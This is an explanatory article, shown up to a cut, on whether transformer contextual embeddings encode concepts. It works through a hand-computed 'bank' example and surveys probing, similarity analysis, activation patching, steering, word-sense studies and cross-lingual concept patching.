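# Do transformers' contextual embeddings already carry concepts, and what would a separate concept representation add?

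## What is a contextual embedding, and what would make it conceptual?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small unit of text, and then rewrites them layer by layer, each time mixing in information from the surrounding text. A contextual embedding is the vector at one place in the text after a given layer. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text but ends up with a different one after "river" than after "loan".

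A concept here is a representation of a kind, a property or a relation that stays usable across different words and contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, similarly defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". The survey adds that a concept doesn't need a human name, since a network may use units that people have no word for.

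Researchers disagree about how far contextual embeddings already carry concepts, and several groups have proposed giving language models a separate representation for them. What this could add depends on what the embeddings already contain.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can be a piece of one, and a space can change how a word is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it and two ("R" and "alph") without. So a word does not always have a single position, and a longer phrase never does. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to get one vector for a whole passage, using the vector at the last token or averaging the vectors over all tokens.

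Each token in the model's vocabulary has a static embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up in a table. Training sets the numbers in this table and all the model's other parameters. In next-token prediction, the standard training task, the model receives real text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that did follow more probable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT among the models trained this way.

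Static embeddings alone can support a little prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could still learn which token tends to follow which, so that "Obama" becomes likely after "Barack", but it couldn't use any words before "Barack" to make that prediction.

The model's layers turn the static embedding into a contextual one. At every token position the model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which begins as the static embedding. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different kinds of information can be stored in different subspaces, which are sets of directions within the vector space. What one layer writes into a subspace stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream"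 to "embedding" because the vector at one position, such as that of the word "bank", often has subspaces devoted to other tokens.

### One layer, step by step

A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. If h is the vector at some position before the layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + (output of head 1) + (output of head 2) + …

new h = h′ + (feed-forward output computed from h′)

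The new vector is therefore the old vector, plus the heads' outputs, plus the feed-forward output. Nothing overwrites the old vector. After any number of layers, the residual stream equals the static embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. (Real models also rescale the vectors before each part; Barez and colleagues leave that step out of their equations, and so does the example below.)

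An attention head copies information from some token positions into another. It does so with four learned matrices, each of which turns one vector into another:

- The query matrix turns the vector at the receiving position i into a query, qᵢ.
- The key matrix turns the vector at each available position j into a key, kⱼ.
- The value matrix turns the vector at each available position j into a value, vⱼ, which is the material the head can copy.
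- The output matrix turns the head's mixture of values into a vector of full length, ready to add to the residual stream at i.

To get a score for position j, the head multiplies the matching entries of qᵢ and kⱼ, sums the products, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query:

sⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

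aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of exp(s) over all available positions)

Finally the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum through the output matrix.

After attention has brought in information from other positions, the feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix.

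*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoder-only design used by GPT models, in which an attention head at position i can draw only on position i and the positions before it. In these models, a token's vector therefore contains nothing from the words that follow.

### "Bank" by hand

Suppose that vectors have only three entries. The first stands for waterside things, the second for money, and the third marks the word "bank" itself. Let the static embeddings be

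bank = (1, 1, 1), river = (2, 0, 0), loan = (0, 2, 0).

The layer has one head. Its query is the third entry of the vector, so the query at "bank" is 1. Its key is the first entry plus the second minus the third, which gives 2 for "river", 2 for "loan" and 1 for "bank". Queries and keys have one entry each, so √d is 1 and dividing by it has no effect. The value and output matrices together copy the first two entries and discard the third.

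Take the text "river bank". At "bank", the score for "river" is 1 × 2 = 2, and the score for "bank" is 1 × 1 = 1. Softmax gives "river" a weight of e² / (e² + e) = 0.73 and leaves 0.27 for "bank". The head's output is

0.73 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 1, 0) = (1.73, 0.27, 0),

and adding it to the old vector gives (2.73, 1.27, 1).

The feed-forward network has two units. The first computes how much the first entry exceeds the second, adds half of that excess to the first entry, and subtracts half from the second. The second unit does the same with the entries swapped. Here the first entry exceeds the second by 1.46, so only the first unit is active. It contributes (0.73, −0.73, 0), and the layer's output is (3.46, 0.54, 1).

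For "loan bank", as in "home loan bank", the same arithmetic runs the other way round:

| At the position of "bank" | After "river" | After "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| Static embedding | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Attention weights (earlier word; "bank") | 0.73; 0.27 | 0.73; 0.27 |
| Head's output | (1.73, 0.27, 0) | (0.27, 1.73, 0) |
| Feed-forward output | (0.73, −0.73, 0) | (−0.73, 0.73, 0) |
| Vector after the layer | (3.46, 0.54, 1) | (0.54, 3.46, 1) |

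Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two vectors are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the two "bank" vectors starts at 1 and falls to 0.36 after one layer.

When the order is reversed, as in "bank loan", the position of "bank" can attend only to itself. All the attention weight falls on "bank", the head adds (1, 1, 0), the feed-forward network adds nothing, and the resulting vector is (2, 2, 1). The vector is the same in "bank river", because the clarifying word comes after "bank" and only a later position can combine the two. A test that takes a decoder model's vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" will therefore find no trace of "river", even if the model handles the sentence well.

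Unlike these vectors, real ones have entries that nobody has assigned meanings to. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate the matrices that read from and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A meaningful direction can therefore involve thousands of entries, and researchers have to search for it.

### Attention weights and the content of the vector

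In the table, the attention weights are the same in both columns, but the final vectors point in quite different directions. The weights determine only how much a head takes from each position. Elhage and colleagues treat this as separable from what the head takes. In their account, queries and keys determine the weights, while the value and output matrices determine what is copied. Ferrando and colleagues add that a weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a head can put a large weight on a position and copy almost nothing from it. Whether a model has concepts is therefore a question about its vectors rather than its attention weights.

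The information that attention heads copy may not need to include context. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a twelve-layer model with 135 million parameters in which the values in the last third of the layers came from static embeddings alone. Its prediction error fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. When they used context-free values in all twelve layers, the error rose to 0.872. So that model predicted no worse when its late heads copied only token identity, much as the toy head copies the static content of "river". Context still shaped the queries and keys, which select what to copy, and the residual stream still held what earlier layers had written. The larger model they tested had only 780 million parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest systems.

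### Tests for conceptual content

The toy vector for "bank" responds to context, which is a much weaker property than containing a concept. A vector that changed whenever a comma was added to the sentence would also respond to context.

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest further criteria for a conceptual representation, using the Golden Gate Bridge as their example. A representation of the bridge should respond to many descriptions of it, in many languages. It should be specific to that bridge, because something that responded equally to every famous bridge would represent famous bridges in general. It should causally affect what the model writes about the bridge. It should also be possible to apply the representation wrongly. These criteria and the definition of a concept as something reusable lead to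 five questions.

- Does the vector separate the senses of one word? A static embedding cannot, since it is the same vector every time. A contextual embedding can, but a difference between two vectors is not enough, because a vector may differ merely through having absorbed its neighbours. The differences have to follow the sense, so that "bank" after "loan" groups with "bank" after "mortgage" and "deposit".
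- Does it stay alike across forms of one concept? "Bank", "lender" and the French "banque" should produce something in common. This pulls against the demand for separate senses: the more a vector takes from its surroundings, the less of it stays the same from one text to the next. Barez and colleagues grant that it may take context to settle which concept "bank" expresses, but once that is settled, the concept of a financial institution should be recognisably the same everywhere.
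- Do the relations between concepts match ours? People place loans near mortgages and far from herons. A model could have stable, reusable representations and still arrange them in an order no person would recognise.
- Does the model use it? Information can sit in a vector without affecting anything the model writes.
- Is it about anything in the world? Philosophers call the connection between a representation and the things it is about grounding, and they dispute whether training on text can supply it.

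By these tests, a direction or subspace of the residual stream is a better candidate for a concept than the whole vector. The whole vector at "bank" holds the token's identity, traces of earlier words and information for predicting the next one, so two texts that differ in the words before "bank" will rarely produce exactly the same vector. In the toy example, the difference between the first and second entries encodes the sense, regardless of the third. Barez and colleagues call the general version of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. They report good evidence that some concepts correspond to single directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all of them do.

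### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the toy vectors, a probe could subtract the second entry from the first and treat a positive result as the waterside sense. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, using pairs of passages with matching sentence structure in which only one passage expressed the concept. In Llama-3-8B, an open model with 32 layers, probe accuracy on the last token's static embedding was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but it was well above that in every layer afterward. A single static vector could hardly have encoded ambition, so the layers must have added that information.

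High probe accuracy shows that a vector contains information about a property, but not that the model uses it, since a vector can keep information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple for the form in which the model stores it.

A probe's high accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the embedding contains. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired a real task, such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, with a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed on the control only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.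 They tested vectors from ELMo, an older model that builds contextual embeddings without a transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its near-perfect score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points to 31.4).

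*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe can do no better than memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, which means that the score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Researchers still use adapted versions of the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among vectors taken from the same position in a model's written reasoning, so that a probe that had only learned to recognise positions would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real ones. Low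 selectivity discredits a probe, but high selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

An extension called amnesic probing does test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers identify the direction the probe relies on, remove that component from the vector, and run the rest of the model. Removing the sense direction from the toy vectors turns both (3.46, 0.54, 1) and (0.54, 3.46, 1) into (2, 2, 1), the vector "bank" has when no earlier word clarifies it. If the model's predictions then get worse, the model was using the information, provided that the removal took out nothing else. If they stay the same, the test shows little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

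### Representational similarity analysis

Two systems may have vectors of different lengths whose entries don't correspond, so representational similarity analysis compares their tables of similarities instead. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) presents it as a way to compare brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* applies the method to 24 pictured objects. For each brain measure and each layer of an artificial network, the researchers first computed how much the response patterns differed between every pair of objects, 276 pairs in all. They then correlated the resulting tables. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São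 Paulo, which can be alike or unlike regardless of how much land each city covers.

When one of the tables contains human similarity ratings, the method gives direct evidence on whether a model arranges concepts as people do. A high correlation means that the two arrangements are similar for the chosen items. A coarse distinction that both share, such as separating animals from tools, can produce a high correlation, so the result depends heavily on which items the researchers pick. People and models can also produce the same arrangement for different reasons. People may put doctors near nurses because of the work they do, while a model may do so because the words appear in the same sentences. Like a probe, the analysis doesn't show whether the model uses the arrangement.

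### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a way to test how a model's internal vectors affect its output. Researchers run the model on one text and store its vectors, then run it on another text, replace a chosen vector with the stored one, and see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If placing a vector from the first run into the second shifts the answer towards "Paris", that vector was enough to cause the change in that setting.

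Patching is the most direct of these tests of use, but its results can be hard to interpret. Patching a whole vector carries over everything in it, so a successful patch does not show which part mattered. Researchers can narrow this down by replacing only the component in one subspace. A patch that changes nothing is also ambiguous. *PatchLens* treats it as a sign that the information was elsewhere, but Ferrando and colleagues report that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for an intervention, which would hide a real effect. They also warn that replacing a vector with zeros or noise can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

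Experiments that patch one place at a time generally cannot show whether a patch would have the same effect if another part of the model had changed too (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*). For example, patching one head might shift a model's preference between two answers by 0.5, but that shift could be different if an earlier head had also changed. Kadu and colleagues tested the missing combinations on a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, and the effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. These added tests supported the assumption that the effect of patching one head does not depend on the other, at least for that pair.

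### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's output. A common method is to average the vectors over texts that show some property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. In the toy example, the difference between "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "loan" is (2.92, −2.92, 0), and adding it to the second vector gives the first. Beckmann and Queloz recount an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers had found a direction that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held its activation at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model generated the answer that it was the bridge.

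That result shows that the direction can control what the model writes. But normal text by definition never produces ten times the maximum, so the result leaves open whether the model relies on the direction at ordinary strength, such as when someone asks about bridges in San Francisco. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may work on one kind of text and fail on another, shift several properties at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the intended concept.

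## Does a word's vector change with what the word means?

A word's vector changes with its meaning, but it also changes when the meaning stays the same. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vectors vary from text to text in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Words like "the", "of" and "to" were among the most variable, though they hardly have separate senses. So different vectors for "bank" in two sentences are weak evidence that the model separates its meanings. The studies differ in how well they check that differences between vectors match differences in meaning.

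### Early findings on word senses

Much of the early work used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its attention heads can use the words after a position as well as those before it, unlike the heads in GPT models. A concept in this work is usually a dictionary sense, such as the financial sense of "bank".

Ethayarajh measured the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors across its contexts. In deeper layers, all vectors point in roughly the same direction, and in GPT-2's last layer even two random words have a similarity close to 1, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random words. After this correction, a word's vectors were less alike in deeper layers in all three models, and on average one fixed vector could account for less than 5% of their variance. The models were not assigning each word one of a few sense vectors, because the vectors of words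 with few senses would then have varied little.

A word's senses form clusters within this variation. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted BERT's vectors for "die" in sentences from Wikipedia and found three well-separated groups for three of its meanings. They then averaged the vectors for each sense in labelled texts and gave every new occurrence the sense whose average was nearest. This scored 71.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while always picking a word's most common sense scored 64.8. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) describes a similar method by Wiedemann and colleagues, which used the nearest labelled examples and achieved the best scores at the time on two standard tests. The same paper notes that BERT improved on meaning-related tasks when researchers also trained it to predict broad sense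 categories, so its vectors had not captured senses perfectly.

Coenen and colleagues also looked for a subspace that holds word senses. A learned projection from 768 dimensions down to 128 kept all of the accuracy (71.2%). But a random projection of the same size reached 69.6%, so the result is only weak evidence that BERT has a subspace dedicated to senses.

Another of their experiments shows that using a word again in a different sense can pull the first use's vector towards that sense, even though the first use's meaning hasn't changed. They took pairs of sentences that used one word in two senses, such as a man who "went to London" and a man who "went prone on his stomach", and joined them with "and". In the last layer, the share of vectors closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead had no such effect.

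### What the clusters in BERT have in common

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's last-layer vectors for about 210,000 words in news text into 1,000 clusters, then asked what the clusters were. They count a group of words as a concept if a person can name what the words share, which may be meaning, grammar or spelling. Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and found 243 (87.1%) meaningful.

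Some of the clusters reflected fine distinctions. One held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its nearest neighbour held decimal numbers used for sums of money, though the numbers looked the same. Another contained "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper" and "Nanny". Some of its words came from sentences that didn't indicate anyone's sex, so the grouping must have come from associations in BERT's training text.

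Since "meaningful" includes shared spelling, 87.1% overstates how many clusters are about meaning. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with ready-made categories, and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words fell into one category. They found that 229 clusters matched on capitalisation, 20 on a shared string of letters and 5 on a suffix, so up to about a quarter matched on form. They also found that 297 matched a part of speech and 96 matched a category from a standard set of semantic tags. These counts overlap, and capital letters mostly mark names, so the clusters held together by form alone must be fewer than a quarter.

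Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) followed up with a study of seven models, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, and found that between 44% and 72% of clusters matched some human-defined category. The highest figure, for the multilingual model XLM-R, is less impressive than it looks because multilingual models cut words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters simply shared a string of letters. Grouping by spelling was most common in the lower layers, and grouping by grammar in the middle and upper ones. General categories of meaning, such as family relations, also matched best in the lower layers. In BERT they matched well even before the first layer, so the static embeddings already group some words by concept without context.

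### Word senses in GPT-style models

The models that people now use are mostly decoders, like GPT-2. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, put ambiguous words into pairs of sentences and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two vectors at every layer. These are their results for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank":

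| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. But the predictions read from these vectors differed most in the late layers. Scott and colleagues infer that the late layers keep the distinction in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. One plausible reason is that late vectors mostly carry information about the next token. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) needed vectors that carry a word's meaning in context, and for this reason used layer 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scott and colleagues also cite work by Ma and colleagues in which the layer that best separated senses differed between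 model families.

To check whether these distances reflect the sense or only the surrounding words, Scott and colleagues also measured control words that kept their sense while the sentence changed order, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.223 for these words and 0.546 for the ambiguous ones, which rules out word order as the explanation. But the two control sentences contain the same words, whereas the sentences for "bank" differ in nearly all of theirs, so some of the distance may come from the neighbouring words rather than the sense. A better control would take "bank" in its financial sense from two quite different sentences and check that those vectors are closer together than the vectors for two different senses.

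Attention heads may help bring the right information to an ambiguous word. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found heads that attend from an ambiguous word to a clarifying one, for instance from "lamb" back to "marinated". During training, abrupt improvements in the model's ability to tell senses apart coincided with changes in these heads. However, the clarifying word in the original test sentences always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have produced the same pattern. The researchers then compared each head's attention to the clarifying word with its usual attention to the preceding token.

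### Context as a displacement

Most words aren't ambiguous the way "bank" is, but context moves their vectors too. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studies this movement in 23 base models (models without further training as assistants) with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. It defines a concept as a word together with the cloud of points formed by the word's vectors in different contexts. Changing the context moves the word from one point in its cloud to another.

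To make the moves comparable, they put about 1,000 words into the same set of templates. The neutral one was "Thinking of the following concept: w." Five others drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of word w in template τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the word's vector (averaged over its tokens if it has several) and τ₀ is the neutral template. In the toy model, "bank" ended at (2, 2, 1) with no helpful word before it and at (3.46, 0.54, 1) after "river", so "river" displaced it by (1.46, −1.46, 0).

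If a template moved every word's vector in the same way, all the displacements would be identical. Hu and colleagues found that the direction along which the displacements varied most accounted for only 7.3% to 14.6% of the variance, in four models at three depths each. The mean squared angle between each displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. They conclude that no single direction dominates.

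This is true of the differences between words, but the words also share much of their movement. The variance figure comes from a covariance, which measures spread around the average and so leaves out any shift common to all the words. The angles suggest that this common shift is large. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so words that stay within about 50 degrees of the average are moving in broadly the same direction. A template therefore seems to shift all words in one direction and to add a smaller shift specific to each word. Hu and colleagues describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that leaves out the word-specific shift.

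They then tested whether the particular part depends on the kind of word, using human ratings of concreteness ("carpet" is very concrete, "belief" is not) and a measure of lexical density, which is high for words with many close neighbours in an older set of static embeddings. The rank correlations below cover the same four models and three depths.

| Property of the word | Correlation with the size of the move | Correlation with its angle from the average direction |
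|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.13 to 0.22 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
| Lexical density | −0.32 to −0.22 | −0.23 to −0.10 |

Abstract words tended to move in more unusual directions, and words in crowded neighbourhoods (those with high lexical density) tended to move less. With about 1,000 words, these patterns are very unlikely to be chance, but they leave most of the variation between words unexplained. Concreteness accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ranking of angles (the square of the strongest correlation, −0.41), and lexical density accounts for 5% to 10% of the variation in the ranking of move sizes. Concreteness had no consistent relation to the size of the move. The correlation was negative a quarter of the way through each model and positive three quarters of the way through.

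The models do agree with each other about these movements. Hu and colleagues used the displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict displacements in three other models. To predict how "justice" moves in Llama, for example, they would find out which other words move like "justice" in Qwen, and then average the movements of those words in Llama:

predicted φ in Llama = Σⱼ sⱼ φⱼ / Σⱼ |sⱼ|

Here φⱼ is the displacement of word j in Llama, and sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of "justice" and word j in Qwen. The averages used 80% of the words to predict the displacements of the other 20%. These predictions were better than those from shuffled similarities or random noise at every depth and in all three target models, both for the size of the displacement and for the part of its direction that differs from the average.

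The models also arranged the words themselves similarly. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths on a measure that compares two tables of similarities and has a maximum of 1. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers assigned words to contexts at random or compared the models with static embeddings, so shared word statistics alone don't explain it.

Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are flexible because context moves each one differently, and stable because the relations among them persist. Their experiments support the claim about flexibility better than the one about stability. They show that the relations persist from one model to another, since each comparison is between two models in the same kind of context. To show whether the relations survive a change of context, they could have compared how one model arranges words in the neutral template and in,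 say, the template about feelings, but they didn't. The templates also don't specify which sense of a word is meant, so "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by bank" could refer to either kind of bank.

### Words made of several tokens

Hu and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's tokens, as did Dalvi and colleagues. Averaging weights the tokens equally, but in decoders only the last token's vector can include information from all the others.

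Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that Llama 2-7B normally reads as one token, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They compared the vector at the last piece with the vector the model produces for the whole word, near the end of the network. For "poor" the cosine similarity was 0.91, so the model had put the word back together. For "error", split into "err" and "or", it was only 0.48.

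"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter took the output of the second layer's attention heads at "or" in successful cases like "poor" and patched it into failed cases like "error". On average, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful results. They also tested pairs that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two.

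The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested. The process took one to five layers in most of them, and five to ten in models with an older way of encoding token positions. Longer words took slightly more layers, with their middle tokens passing information along, but in Llama 2 even six-token words were mostly complete by the seventh of 32 layers.

When the process fails, the model can fail to recognize the word. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicted continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", Llama predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". All these splits were artificial, however. Tokenizers do split names and rare words in practice, but those have no one-token version to compare with.

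*From Tokens to Words* (2024) did include such words. It suggests that models have an inner lexicon, a stock of words they can recognise from a sequence of tokens, and that this lexicon is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. But for 23% of multi-token words, the researchers could never recover the word from the vector at its last token, so the lexicon seems to have gaps.

The last token's vector also loses information in the early layers about the tokens before it, which is another sign of assembly. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used this loss to search for sequences that a model treats as units. High-scoring sequences included "reticulum" and "hydroxyl", but also fragments of mathematical notation and a piece of a database command. A model may store a sequence as a unit just because the sequence is common, so not every such unit is a concept.

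### When the clue comes afterwards

A decoder's vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't reflect "river", which comes later, so some results on word senses are hard to interpret. Scott and colleagues' test sentences include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These are identical up to "pen", so the vectors at "pen" are identical in every layer and contain nothing about which kind of pen is meant. Their patching experiment has the same problem. One of its example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", where swapping the vectors at "bank" changes nothing. Pairs like these can't show whether a decoder separates the senses.

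BERT doesn't have this limitation, because its attention heads can also use later words. Hu and colleagues avoided the limitation by putting each word at the end of its template, followed only by a full stop.

The decoder may still settle the meaning of "bank" at a later token, such as "river" or the verb that follows, where attention can draw on both words. This does happen with split words. The vector for "poor" is at "or", after the model has read "po". For whole phrases, it is an inference from how decoders work, and testing it would require reading the vectors at later tokens too. A low score at "bank" could mean that the model missed the sense, or only that the researchers read the vector at too early a token.

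### How much context the deep layers pass on

Once a word's meaning is settled, it is useful at later positions only if attention heads can carry it there or use it to determine where they attend. But in the small models trained by He and colleagues, the last third of layers performed well even though they copied only token identity.

He and colleagues also let those layers mix contextual values with context-free ones and learn how much weight to give each. The weight on the contextual values fell to nearly zero in several layers, while the weight on the context-free values rose above 10 in the last layer. The mixture predicted no better than context-free values alone. In their larger model, using context-free values in the last third of layers raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. When every layer reused the values from the first layer, the average fell to 0.210,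 and the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 0.396 to 0.230.

So these models have to move context between positions in the earlier layers. This fits the other findings on depth, since models combine the pieces of split words early and the vectors for ambiguous words are furthest apart in the middle layers. In the late layers, a head reading from "bank" copies the same content whether the bank is by a river or lends money. When "poor" is split into tokens, a late head reading from the last one copies only "or". The word's sense can still affect which positions the heads attend to, through the queries and keys. But He and colleagues trained their models with this restriction from the start. Their result shows that a model can learn to manage without contextual values in its late layers, but an ordinary model may still use them.

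## Is one concept represented alike across wordings and languages?

Language models represent many concepts in a form that works across languages, but each vector also holds the word's spelling, grammar and language. The vectors for "book" and the German "Buch" will therefore differ even if the model has one concept for both. Researchers write that concept as BOOK, meaning whatever the words for it in different languages have in common. They look for it by patching vectors between texts in different languages.

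### Patching BOOK into a prompt about LEMON

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied how Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, translates single words. Each prompt gives five example translations, then a new word and an opening quotation mark, and the model supplies the translation. In one prompt, the model has to translate BOOK from German to Italian ("Buch" to "libro"), and in another, LEMON from French to Chinese ("citron" to "柠檬"). The researchers copied the vector at the final quotation mark of the German–Italian prompt over the vector at the same position in the French–Chinese prompt, one layer at a time, using 200 pairs of prompts.

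| Layer of the patch | Most likely output | What the patched vector already holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (LEMON in Chinese) | Nothing about this particular translation |
| 12–16 | "limone" (LEMON in Italian) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (BOOK in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

Patches up to layer 11 have no effect because the representation at the quotation mark does not yet contain any information about the task beyond the prompt's layout. Dumas and colleagues checked this by patching from prompts that paired random words in random languages, which also had no effect in those layers.

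"Limone" is surprising because it is the correct answer to neither prompt. By layer 12, the vector at the quotation mark encodes that the answer should be in Italian, but not which word to translate. After the patch, later layers still get the concept from "citron" in the French–Chinese prompt, and the model combines it with the language from the other prompt. From about layer 17, the vector also encodes the concept, so the patch transfers both.

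The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, which suggests that it determines them separately. But the results also fit another explanation, in which the model determines the output language first and then converts a specifically French concept of a lemon into an Italian or a Chinese one, with a different procedure for each pair of languages.

The order in which language and concept enter the vector may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues, which found that the concept entered first when multilingual models recalled facts. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the layers that produce "limone" stand out less clearly, so those models seem to work out language and concept at closer to the same time.

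### Averaging a concept over several languages

To decide between the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over several languages. Suppose that the vector for a concept in language i is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z_C + zᵢ. The average over k languages is then

z_C + (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / k.

If languages share a representation of BOOK, averaging across languages leaves the concept part unchanged and blurs only the language parts, so the model should still be able to translate the concept. If each language instead had its own version of BOOK, with concept and language inseparable, the average would be a mixture that no procedure specific to one language pair could handle, and translation should get worse.

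In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues patched the vector at the last token of the word to be translated, such as "Buch", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. With a single source prompt, the model gave BOOK in Chinese with high probability as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. Averaging the vector over five source prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words did not, so the improvement came from mixing languages. They compare it to a majority vote, in which languages whose word leads clearly to the concept make up for those whose word doesn't.

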